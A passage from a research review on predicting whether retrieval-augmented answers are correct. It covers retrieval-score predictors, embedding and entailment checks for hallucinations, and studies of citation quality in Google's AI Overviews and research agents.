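No predictor was best with all three search methods. A-Pair-Ratio was the best of the five with E5 but useless with MonoT5. NQC's correlation with answer quality had the wrong sign with MonoT5, so answers tended to be slightly worse when the retrieval scores were more spread out. Tian, Fang and colleagues attribute such failures to the distribution of MonoT5's scores, which does not fit the assumptions behind NQC. A developer who adds a reranker such as MonoT5 may therefore also need a different confidence signal.

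The combined figures also slightly overstate how well retrieval scores predict correctness. One of the five predictors, BERT-QPP, is a trained model that processes the text of the question and the top passage, so it uses more than scores and embeddings. Tian and colleagues combined the predictors in a weighted sum, with weights fitted on 8,757 other questions with known answers. Answer perplexity needed no such training and did about as well alone.

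### Answer perplexity with documents in the prompt

Adding answer perplexity to the five retrieval predictors raised the correlation by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain was statistically significant with all three search methods. The two kinds of signal therefore contain partly different information. Adding the perplexity of the retrieved text, which measures how improbable the passages are under the model given the question, raised the correlation a little further. The best combination reached a correlation of 0.40.

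But this comparison doesn't test retrieval scores against self-knowledge alone, because Llama-3-8B had the passages in its prompt when it answered. Its perplexity reflects both its training and those passages. A model that copies "Hans-Paul Schwefel" from the wrong IEEE booklet may have very low perplexity, even if it would have been very uncertain without the document. Tian and colleagues did not test the model's closed-book confidence.

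Tian and colleagues used the E5 retriever and varied the number of passages in the prompt from two to ten. As they added passages, the retrieval predictors became less accurate, both individually and combined, while answer perplexity became steadily more accurate. With ten passages, the full combination of predictors was only slightly better than perplexity alone.

They attribute the decline to the difficulty of analysing long prompts. QPP methods treat documents as separate units and don't capture how passages complete or contradict one another once the model processes them together. A simpler reason is that A-Pair-Ratio, the only retrieval predictor in this comparison, always uses the same ten of the top 100 passages, so its value for a question stays the same whether the prompt contains two passages or ten. The top score doesn't change either, even though each added passage can change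 the answer.

Tian and colleagues do not explain the improvement in answer perplexity, but it is possibly because the model computes perplexity after processing every passage. If several passages agree on a name, the model can give that name with high confidence. If they conflict or lack the answer, its probabilities may be more evenly divided. This would make perplexity a better guide to whether the answer is correct, but a weaker measure of the model's prior knowledge.

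### Predicting the gain from retrieval

A builder may also want to know whether retrieval helped. Tian and colleagues define the utility of the retrieved passages as a difference:

utility = F1 with the passages − F1 without them

Utility was harder to predict than answer quality. The five retrieval predictors together reached a correlation of 0.20 to 0.22 with utility, while answer perplexity reached only 0.14 to 0.15. Combining the retrieval predictors with perplexity gave 0.23 to 0.25.

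Utility is hard to predict from a retrieval score partly because it also depends on the closed-book answer, which the score does not reflect. The correct IEEE booklet has a utility of 0 for a model that already knows the winner, and 1 for a model that would otherwise have answered "Jürgen Schmidhuber". Utility is also 0 when the model is wrong both with and without retrieval, so a perfect search and a useless one can have the same utility.

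A relevant passage can even stop the model from answering correctly. Asked who won the most MVP awards in the NBA, the model correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" from memory. It no longer gave the right answer when the prompt included a relevant passage that describes a player who won the award a record six times but doesn't name him.

Tian and colleagues tested only one dataset and one small model, and they call for broader tests. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) reports broader tests, though only for predicting the gain from retrieval. The tests used three sets of questions, two search methods and two models, Falcon-3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B. Predictors based on the distribution of scores, including NQC, mostly had Pearson correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 with the gain. (Pearson correlation measures how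 closely two quantities follow a straight line.) The weakness of such predictors is therefore not limited to Llama-3-8B or Natural Questions. Both models are still small by 2026 standards, and all the questions concern facts in Wikipedia.

Dado and colleagues got much better results by training a separate model on 24,000 questions to predict the gain using the text of the question and the passages. It beat every score-based predictor by a significant margin in 34 of 36 configurations, with correlations of up to 0.50. The text evidently contains much information that a search engine loses when it reduces each passage to a single number. Predictors with access to the answering model's internal states did better still.

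Even a perfect prediction of search quality would not reliably predict whether the answer is correct, because the best search results do not always produce the best answer. Arabzadeh and colleagues took 56 questions from a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation and had GPT-4o write 30 rewordings of each. The wording that gave the best ranking of documents often did not lead to the best answer, which they call a "utility gap". Query performance prediction (QPP) could still pick wordings that improved on the original question. But predictors that used only the wording often did as well as those that also used the search results, so the retrieval scores added little in this task. With only 56 questions, small differences between predictors could easily be noise.

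### When the model writes its own queries

In an agentic system, a retrieval score measures how well a passage matches the model's own query rather than the user's question. Tian, Fang and colleagues studied two such systems, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, both trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. When asked "who will take the throne after the queen dies?", Search-R1 first searched for the question itself and found a page about the British succession, which was on the right subject but not enough for the model to answer. It then searched for the heir apparent to Elizabeth II and answered "Charles, Prince of Wales".

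The test used the same 3,610 questions and three search methods as the work with Llama-3-8B, and each search returned three passages. The table gives the rank correlation of the final answer's F1 with two scores from the first search, then with the total number of searches. It has no top-score figure for BM25 because the study used this predictor only with neural search methods.

| System and search method | Top score | Spread (NQC) | Number of searches |
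|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, BM25 | – | 0.13 | −0.28 |
| Search-R1, BM25 + MonoT5 | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Search-R1, E5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.32 |
| R1-Searcher, BM25 | – | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| R1-Searcher, BM25 + MonoT5 | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| R1-Searcher, E5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.11 |

The correlations are again positive and weak, and they depend on the model that uses the results. With E5, the top score's correlation with answer correctness was 0.24 for Search-R1 and 0.09 for R1-Searcher. For A-Pair-Ratio, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.03. Tian and colleagues suggest that Search-R1 makes better use of what it retrieves, so poor retrieval harms its answers more. Search-R1 had also been trained on Natural Questions, unlike R1-Searcher.

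The last column, the number of searches, deserves more attention than the study gives it. Answers tended to be worse when the model had searched more often, and in five of the six set-ups this count was more closely related to answer quality than any of the QPP predictors. The count comes from the model's behaviour rather than from the search engine, because it depends on the model's decisions about whether it has enough information. It may also just reflect how hard the question is. A practical drawback is that the final count is known only once the model has stopped searching, while the first retrieval score is available at the start.

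In a follow-up study, *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) made the model answer after every round of searching and measured the quality of each answer. In most attempts, only one round changed the answer substantially. Trained predictors reached a Pearson correlation above 0.43 with the quality of the current answer, but the gain from the latest round was again harder to predict. Using these predictions to stop early removed about 11% of the rounds and kept about 98% of the answer quality. The predictors used text from the queries, passages and reasoning, so these results don't show that retrieval scores alone can predict answer quality.

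### A score-based predictor for a nuclear regulator

Veselý (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a failed search leaves a recognisable pattern in the whole list of scores, even when the top score looks normal. In *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, a thesis at the Czech Technical University in Prague, Veselý designed a confidence signal for the Czech State Office for Nuclear Safety, which cannot send its documents to an outside AI provider. The signal had to run locally and add almost no delay.

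The method, GeneralQPP, computes 24 features. Fifteen describe the shape of the list of scores, four describe the similarity scores across the whole collection, and five describe the question, for instance its length and whether it contains a number. A small classifier, trained on questions with known outcomes, uses these features to estimate the probability that the search succeeded, rather than the probability that the answer is correct. A search succeeds if at least one of the top ten pages fully answers the question by itself.

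Eight searches that Veselý plots illustrate the idea. In four easy successes, the first page scored 0.32 to 0.34 higher than the tenth. In two failures, this gap was about 0.01. It was also small in two harder successes, at 0.02 and 0.03, because several good pages ranked near the top. A second feature, the average of the top three scores minus the average of ranks 11 to 30, still separated the harder successes (about 0.05) from the failures (0.02 to 0.03).

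One test used ViDoRe, a benchmark of 14,514 questions about page images in eight fields such as finance and physics. The other used 1,510 questions that GPT-4o wrote about Czech nuclear regulations, including 500 that could not be answered from the collection. The table's first two columns give the AUROC for predicting a successful search, and the last gives the AUROC for telling answerable Czech questions from unanswerable ones.

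| Method | ViDoRe | Czech regulations | Unanswerable Czech questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.593 | 0.545 | 0.489 |
| Top score, NQC, Dense-QPP and A-Pair-Ratio | 0.643 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| 18 older predictors | 0.835 | 0.891 | 0.922 |
| GeneralQPP | 0.856 | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| Language model as judge | 0.649 | 0.876 | 0.886 |

The top similarity score identified unanswerable questions no better than chance, averaging 0.417 for them and 0.410 for answerable ones. GeneralQPP did far better using a fuller set of scores from the same search engine. When Veselý set its cutoff to accept 90% of ordinary answerable questions, it also accepted 12% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 28% for the judge.

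The judge was Qwen3.5-35B, a local model that received the retrieved pages. It took 6.3 seconds per question, while GeneralQPP took 2 milliseconds. The paper version, *Your Retriever Already Knows* (Veselý, Průšek and Franc, 2026), acknowledges that a stronger judge could narrow the gap.

Some of the success on unanswerable questions could come from their style. GPT-4o wrote them to different instructions, and the classifier can use features such as average word length. But style can't explain most of the result, because the 18 older predictors reached 0.922 without such features.

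The larger weakness is that prediction gets worse on new material. The ViDoRe AUROC of 0.856 comes from training a separate classifier for each field. With a single classifier and one ranking for all eight fields, the AUROC was 0.771. When Veselý trained on seven fields and tested on the eighth, the AUROC averaged 0.706. A reduced set of 13 features raised this to 0.719, but Veselý had chosen them to maximise that average. All the tests used one embedding model, so nobody yet knows whether the patterns hold for others.

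Predicting a successful search also differs from predicting a correct answer. Veselý assumes that a model given a page with enough information to answer the question will generally use it faithfully, but acknowledges that the model may still mishandle the page, or may answer correctly by combining several pages that each contain only part of the information. The model may also already know the answer.

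An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all searches succeed, and the model is right 70% of the time after a successful search and 30% of the time after a failed one. Then 70% of right answers follow a successful search, as do 30% of wrong ones. A predictor that identified every successful search without error would have an AUROC for correct answers of

0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70

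A predictor with an AUROC of 0.856 for successful searches, and no other information about the answer, would have an AUROC of only about 0.64 for correct answers. The drop would be smaller for a model that depended entirely on its documents and larger for one that could often answer correctly without them.

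## Can embedding distance between an answer and its sources reveal an error?

A search engine computes its scores before the model writes anything, so they cannot reveal that the model misread a page. Some builders therefore compare the finished answer with the retrieved text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, states the assumption behind this check, which is that a faithful answer should have an embedding close to those of its sources. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.)

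The software embeds the answer *a* and each source sentence *s* and keeps the best match:

similarity(a) = max over s of cos(a, s)

If an answer's cosines with three source sentences are 0.62, 0.91 and 0.55, its similarity to the sources is the highest of the three, 0.91, and its distance from them is 1 − 0.91, or 0.09. The software flags the answer as a probable error when the similarity falls below a cutoff.

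### A changed date or a "not"

Suppose the source reads "Hans-Paul Schwefel received the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2011" and the model answers with the same sentence but with 2010 as the year. The answer is false, but it differs from the source by only one digit. A correct paraphrase could easily have a lower embedding similarity to the source.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured this effect for negation. In one example, the embedding model bge-base-en-v1.5 gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" and 0.96 with its negation. Any cutoff that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the negation. Seven of the eight other models also scored the negation higher, and the eighth scored the two equally.

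This example is worse than average. Among sentence pairs that people rated nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. For roughly equivalent pairs, the negation was closer 52% of the time. Length probably makes the problem worse, since changing one word alters a smaller share of a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a long sentence that has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its negation and 0.96 with a rewording that keeps its meaning.

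Embedding models have similar trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers, one naming a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The best result for any model and number format was 74%. The study left out dates because comparing them is more complex, so it didn't test cases like the Schwefel example, which remains an illustration.

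### The Semantic Illusion

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether a cutoff can catch nearly all false answers without flagging too many good ones. The detector averages three scores, each of which is higher when the answer looks less supported:

1. The embedding distance between the answer and the closest source sentence, using the same model as in the polar bear example.
2. One minus the probability that the source implies the answer, as estimated by an entailment model. Such a model takes two texts and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
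3. The share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the words of the source.

Sinha set the cutoff by conformal prediction, using about 600 false answers, so that it should catch 95% of new ones. This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, in which the detector flags a supported answer. The false alarm rate varied greatly between test sets.

| Test set | Source of the false answers | False alarms |
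|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other documents | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Responses by GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral | 88% |
| HaluEval | Answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

A swapped answer usually concerns another subject, so it is easy to detect. But on HaluEval, false answers had an average score of 0.332, close to the 0.302 for supported ones. Sinha calls this resemblance the "semantic illusion" and advises builders to stop using cosine similarity for safety.

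### Problems with the 100% figure

A 95% target is strict because the few errors that are hardest to detect determine the cutoff. A revised version of the paper, which Sinha posted a day later, shows this with the entailment model alone. The model gave supported answers an average probability of 0.93 and false ones 0.42, and its AUROC was 0.81. But some false answers scored almost 1, so catching 95% of all false answers meant flagging everything below about 0.999, including virtually every supported answer. Embedding distance alone had an AUROC of 0.72. It is too weak for a safety guarantee, but it could help a builder decide which answers a person should check first.

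Some of the samples are also small. The RAGTruth test included only 65 supported answers, so its false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%. In WikiBio, 92% of the answers are false, which leaves few supported ones to test. All the models that produced the errors date from 2023 or earlier.

A more basic problem is that Sinha defines higher scores as more suspicious, yet the rule in the revised version flags answers at or below the cutoff. If the software followed that rule on HaluEval, it would flag nearly all supported answers even if the score separated the two groups perfectly. But the 0% on swapped answers doesn't fit this explanation, so the rule may be a misprint.

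A comparison with a language model also casts doubt on embedding-based detection. Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini 200 HaluEval examples and asked whether each response was faithful to its document. The model caught 67% of the errors, not 95%, with a false alarm rate of 7%. At the same 67% detection rate, the embedding-based detector had a false alarm rate of about 78%.

The judge is clearly better on these figures, but the detector's result is strange. Flagging answers at random would catch 67% of errors with 67% false alarms, so the detector did worse than chance, even though false answers had the higher average score. A reversed rule could produce this pattern. The figure also conflicts with the AUROC of 0.81 that the revised version gives for the average of the three scores. A score that catches 67% of errors only at a false alarm rate of 78% can have an AUROC of at most

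0.78 × 0.67 + 0.22 × 1 = 0.74

The judge's advantage is uncertain too. Its yes-or-no verdicts, with a true positive rate of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 0.07, give an AUROC of (1 + 0.67 − 0.07)/2 = 0.80. That is about the same as the entailment model's, but the revised version reports 0.94 for the judge. Sinha also prices 1,000 judgements at $0.10 in one version and $15 in the other. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the 100% figure is poor evidence of a limit on embeddings.

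### False answers written to order

ChatGPT wrote the errors in HaluEval on request, though Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and the relevant text, and asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT produced two candidates by different methods and then chose the more plausible one. For a question about a politician's party, the right answer was "Conservative" and the false one was "Labour Party". This selection favours errors that are hard to detect, so it may exaggerate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use.

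The procedure also made many false answers easy to spot by length alone. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, advises against using HaluEval because its false answers tend to be longer. On HaluEval's question-answering part, a rule that labels every answer over 27 characters false is right 93.3% of the time. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same tendency in HaluEval and in answers that models gave without being asked to invent anything.

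These quirks may help explain a much better result on the same benchmark. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.941 on 10,000 HaluEval questions for cosine similarity, apparently between the answer and the question, not the source. A measure that uses the source had an AUROC of 0.805. It divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and source, so it is low when an answer stays close to the question and makes little use of the source.

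To test whether such success carries over, Marín collected 212 false answers that one person had written from memory. As measured by an embedding model, the true answer was closer to the question than the false one in 69% to 78% of cases, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.365, so the false answer was usually closer.

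Marín's explanation is that embeddings mostly reflect vocabulary, subject and sentence form, so "Sydney" fits the question "What is the capital of Australia?" as well as "Canberra" does. Errors that used vocabulary from a neighbouring subject, such as protein folding in an answer about gene editing, were easier to detect. The detection rate was 88% in fields where such errors were typical and 57% in fields where answers, such as explanations of programming commands, follow a fixed template.

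Most of these tests compare answers with questions, but the explanation applies equally to comparing answers with sources. Together with the results on negation and numbers, the tests support a narrower conclusion than Sinha's. Embedding distance can catch an off-topic answer, but it is unreliable when an otherwise appropriate sentence contains a wrong detail.

### Combining entailment with the model's uncertainty

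An entailment model is better suited to such details in principle, because its task is to judge whether one text follows from another. It still judges only support. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine it with the answering model's own uncertainty in a method called FRANQ. If *F* is the probability that the retrieved text supports a claim, then

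Pr(true) = F × Pr(true | supported) + (1 − F) × Pr(true | unsupported)

They estimate *F* with AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. For long answers, they base the estimate for supported claims on the probability the answering model assigns to the claim's words with the documents in the prompt. For unsupported claims, they use the probability of the same words without the documents. For short answers, they have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers differ. They then use labelled examples to convert these measures into probabilities, separately for supported and unsupported claims.

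Suppose *F* is 0.1 and claims that the source supports are true 80% of the time. If the model's own knowledge makes the claim 90% likely, the result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89. If its knowledge makes the claim only 30% likely, the result is 0.35. An entailment check alone would score both claims at 0.1.

The main test of short answers used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, including SimpleQA and Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages per question. Fadeeva and colleagues report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how useful a score is for choosing which answers to reject. PRR is 0 if the score does no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if using it rejects every wrong answer before any correct one.

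| Answering model | AlignScore alone | Best single uncertainty measure | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
| Llama 8B | 0.224 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.372 | 0.464 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.283 |

FRANQ did far better than AlignScore alone with most models, but it beat the best uncertainty measure by only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of its predictive power therefore seems to come from the model's uncertainty rather than the comparison with the source. FRANQ is still practical because a builder need not know in advance which uncertainty measure suits a model, and the best one varied. But these measures also reflect the documents in the prompt, as answer perplexity did in the tests by Tian and colleagues.

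The results for long answers come from only 76 questions and are less stable. For example, a variant of FRANQ that ignores support when it converts scores into probabilities had a PRR of 0.401 with Gemma 4B and −0.047 with Llama 8B.

### When the source is wrong

When the aim is to find false answers, a check against a source can wrongly reject a true statement because the source doesn't mention it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that language models used as judges often mark correct additional facts as hallucinations when their instructions ask about faithfulness to a short reference answer. Instructions that distinguish between facts that are absent from the reference and facts that contradict it greatly reduced this error for most judges.

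The check can also accept a false statement when the source contains the same mistake. For example, an answer copied from a misprinted IEEE booklet would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the booklet's text and pass any sound entailment check.

Fadeeva and colleagues created this situation by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors, such as altered dates, people or places, into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore's PRR with Llama 3B fell from 0.207 to −0.028, slightly worse than rejecting answers at random. The probability that the model assigned to the same answer without the documents became more useful, and its PRR rose from 0.247 to 0.412. FRANQ reached 0.478 in this test, and they found that this closed-book probability was also the best measure to use for supported claims. Llama 3B's limited knowledge provided evidence about the falsified passages that comparing the answer with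 those passages could not.

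## What do citations show about an answer?

Users see an answer's citations but rarely see how closely the answer matches its sources. Researchers measure citation quality in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same text.

### Four measures of one answer

Suppose a model has retrieved the IEEE's awards booklets for 2010 and 2011 and writes four sentences about the Frank Rosenblatt Award.

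| Sentence | Cited source | Does that source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Sugeno won the award in 2010. | 2010 booklet | Yes |
| The IEEE honoured his work on fuzzy sets. | 2010 booklet | Yes |
| Hans-Paul Schwefel won the award in 2011. | 2010 booklet | No, but the 2011 booklet does |
| Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early neural network. | None | – |

All four sentences are true. Three of them carry a citation, so citation coverage is 75%. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, is two of three, or 67%. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines citation recall as the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite, which here is two of four, or 50%.

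A change that raises one of these measures can lower another. Deleting the wrong citation would raise precision to 100%, lower coverage to 50% and leave recall unchanged. Citing the 2011 booklet instead would raise precision to 100% and recall to 75%.

None of these figures measures citation faithfulness. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. If the model wrote the first sentence from memory, its citation would fail the third condition, but the text would look the same.

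### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026, The New York Times published an audit of AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. The AI startup Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex ones, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. According to the article, which also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning the linked pages did not completely support them, rose from 37% to 56%.

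Multiplying these figures gives shares of all answers.

| Outcome | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but ungrounded | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), gives the 37% and 56% as shares of all overviews rather than of correct ones. On that reading, the ungrounded share of correct answers rose from 42% to 60%. The 37% and 56% come from only 158 questions that had usable results in both rounds, so the 19-point rise between them has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The level under Gemini 3 is more certain. In a larger sample of 1,609 overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct with at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

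"Ungrounded" is also a broad category. Oumi marked an overview correct if it answered the question, but fully supported only if the sources backed every claim in it. An overview that gives the right year and cites a good source for it still counts as ungrounded if it includes one unsupported aside. The overviews averaged about three claims each. If Gemini 3 writes longer overviews than Gemini 2 did, that alone could raise the ungrounded share.

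### Does support predict a correct answer?

A signal can predict correctness only if it differs between right and wrong answers, so the grounding rate of correct answers must be compared with that of wrong answers. Webb's breakdown of 4,876 claims allows this comparison.

| Claims | Supported (share of all claims) | Unsupported (share of all claims) | Support rate within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
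| In correct overviews | 63% | 29% | 68% |
| In wrong overviews | 4% | 4% | About 50% |

Claims are supported more often in correct overviews, but the difference is modest. A supported claim has a 94% chance of coming from a correct overview, compared with 88% for an unsupported one. Using the support of a single claim to distinguish correct overviews from incorrect ones gives an AUROC of about 0.59, close to the rough estimates for the top retrieval score in the tests by Tian and colleagues.

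Webb does not give the share of the 137 wrong overviews that were fully supported, but only 43% of the 1,472 correct ones were. Even if none of the wrong overviews were fully supported, using full support to distinguish correct overviews from wrong ones would give an AUROC of just 0.71. Accepting only fully supported overviews would reject 842 correct answers and at most 137 wrong ones.

An answer can be wrong even when it links to a page with the correct information. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own page, which lists him, but stated in its overview that there was no record of his induction. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the three cited pages had no date, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years, so the wrong answer arguably had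 some support.

### Google's objections

Google replied that the study had "serious holes". In a fuller statement to Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the company objected that one AI had graded another, that SimpleQA is full of errors, and that its questions do not resemble what people search for.

Errors in SimpleQA could affect the accuracy figure. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of its items were faulty, so up to a third of the 9% of answers counted as wrong might be due to the benchmark's mistakes. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% on a corrected version that Google made. The errors don't affect the grounding figures, which measure whether a linked page supports a claim.

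Google's complaint about the choice of questions is reasonable. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its models had failed, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The questions are therefore harder than ordinary searches. Maarten Sap, a language-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the complaint was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluation was still crucial.

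The objection to AI grading applies most to the grounding figures. Oumi used its own model to judge whether sources supported the claims, and it sells tools for building such models. In a small sample of 25 accurate overviews, people who checked the model's verdicts found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi also compared each overview with the passages that Google's links highlighted and could not see everything Gemini had received, so some "unsupported" claims may have support elsewhere on the same page.

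### Unsupported statements in research agents

Research agents, which vendors sell as "deep research", search the web many times and write a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them and four search products in August 2025, using 303 questions. Of these, 168 concerned debated subjects such as alternative energy, and 135 came from experts in various fields.

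They split each answer into statements, and GPT-5 judged whether each listed source supported each statement. A relevant statement counts as unsupported if no listed source supports it. This measure is more lenient than citation recall. The Schwefel sentence above would pass because the 2011 booklet supports it, even though the model cited the wrong one. An answer to a debate question counts as overconfident if it presents only one side and its tone is rated the most confident of five grades.

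| Research agent | Sources per answer | Unsupported statements | Citation precision | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 15.2% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 11.2% |
| YouChat | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 19.6% |
| Copilot | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 5.6% |

The number of sources an answer lists is a poor guide to whether they support its statements. YouChat listed three times as many sources as GPT-5 and had six times the share of unsupported statements, although the two agents with the fewest sources did worst. Tone is no better a guide, since Copilot never met the definition of overconfidence, yet its sources failed to support nine in ten of its relevant statements.

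The highest figures warrant some caution. GPT-5's judgments of whether statements were supported correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations each, and more than half were accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost none of the relevant statements had any support. Perhaps the accurate citations were mostly on statements the study classed as irrelevant to the question. All these products have also changed since the study.

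### Citations to pages that never existed

Some of the web addresses that language models cite don't work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses cited by ten models and agents. If an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated, though the archive is incomplete and may have missed some real pages.

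Between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed, depending on the model, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. That second share was 10.7% for the two research agents together and 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. Google's agent, at 13.3%, accounts for almost all of the difference. OpenAI's was at 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models, so research agents as a class are not necessarily worse.

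Citing more sources did not make each citation more reliable. In a larger test on expert questions, GPT-5.1 cited 46 web addresses per question, and 8.5% of them failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 11 per question, and 4.2% failed.

This problem is unusually easy to fix, because software can test an address without understanding the page. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker, the share of addresses in the models' final answers that were known to fail dropped below 1%. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

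### Where research agents lose their sources

Low citation recall can mean that an agent invented a statement or only lost track of a true statement's source. Hirsch and colleagues distinguished these cases in three open-source research systems. In each system, some agents search, others take notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The method starts with a badly cited sentence in the report and works backwards, comparing each agent's output with its input, until it finds where the error began.

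It sorts errors into four types. A hallucination is a statement that the agent's input does not support. In the other three, the input supports the statement, but the agent relied on uncited material, dropped the citation, or kept only some of the citations it needed.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that were hallucinations | Errors that began with the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 84.7% |
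| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 100% |

MS-Agent's citation recall was low mostly because its reports sometimes cited the identifiers of internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. A builder who measured only citation recall would miss this difference, which matters a great deal for whether the statements are true.

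The results cover 20 research tasks, and the automatic verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts 76% of the time. In a separate test of 50 tasks, telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so some of that gain may be noise.

Citations can also support an answer's claims just as well when the search has missed important work. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model wrote briefs on 63 research questions. In one condition, it received the papers that human experts had cited on the subject. In the other, it received the results of its own search. With 1,500 characters of each source in the prompt, the cited sources supported 58% of the cited claims in both conditions. But the model cited 60% of the experts' papers when it was given them and only 40% when it relied on its own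 search.

### Citations added after the fact

A citation can lead to a real page that supports the statement and still misrepresent where the statement came from. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory, then looks for a document that supports the answer. A model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from memory and cite a document that happens to mention the city.

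To detect this, they tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. The bare phrase adds no facts, so it should not lead a model that relies on content to cite the altered document.

When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, Command R+ cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for relevant documents that the model had previously left uncited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract describes the result as unfaithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", but the 57% is the share of previously uncited relevant documents that the model cited after they were altered, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

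Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted phrase. The control showed that documents the model already cites elsewhere are unsuitable for the test, because the model is likely to cite them again anyway. For relevant but uncited passages, the planted phrase moved the citation for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web text.

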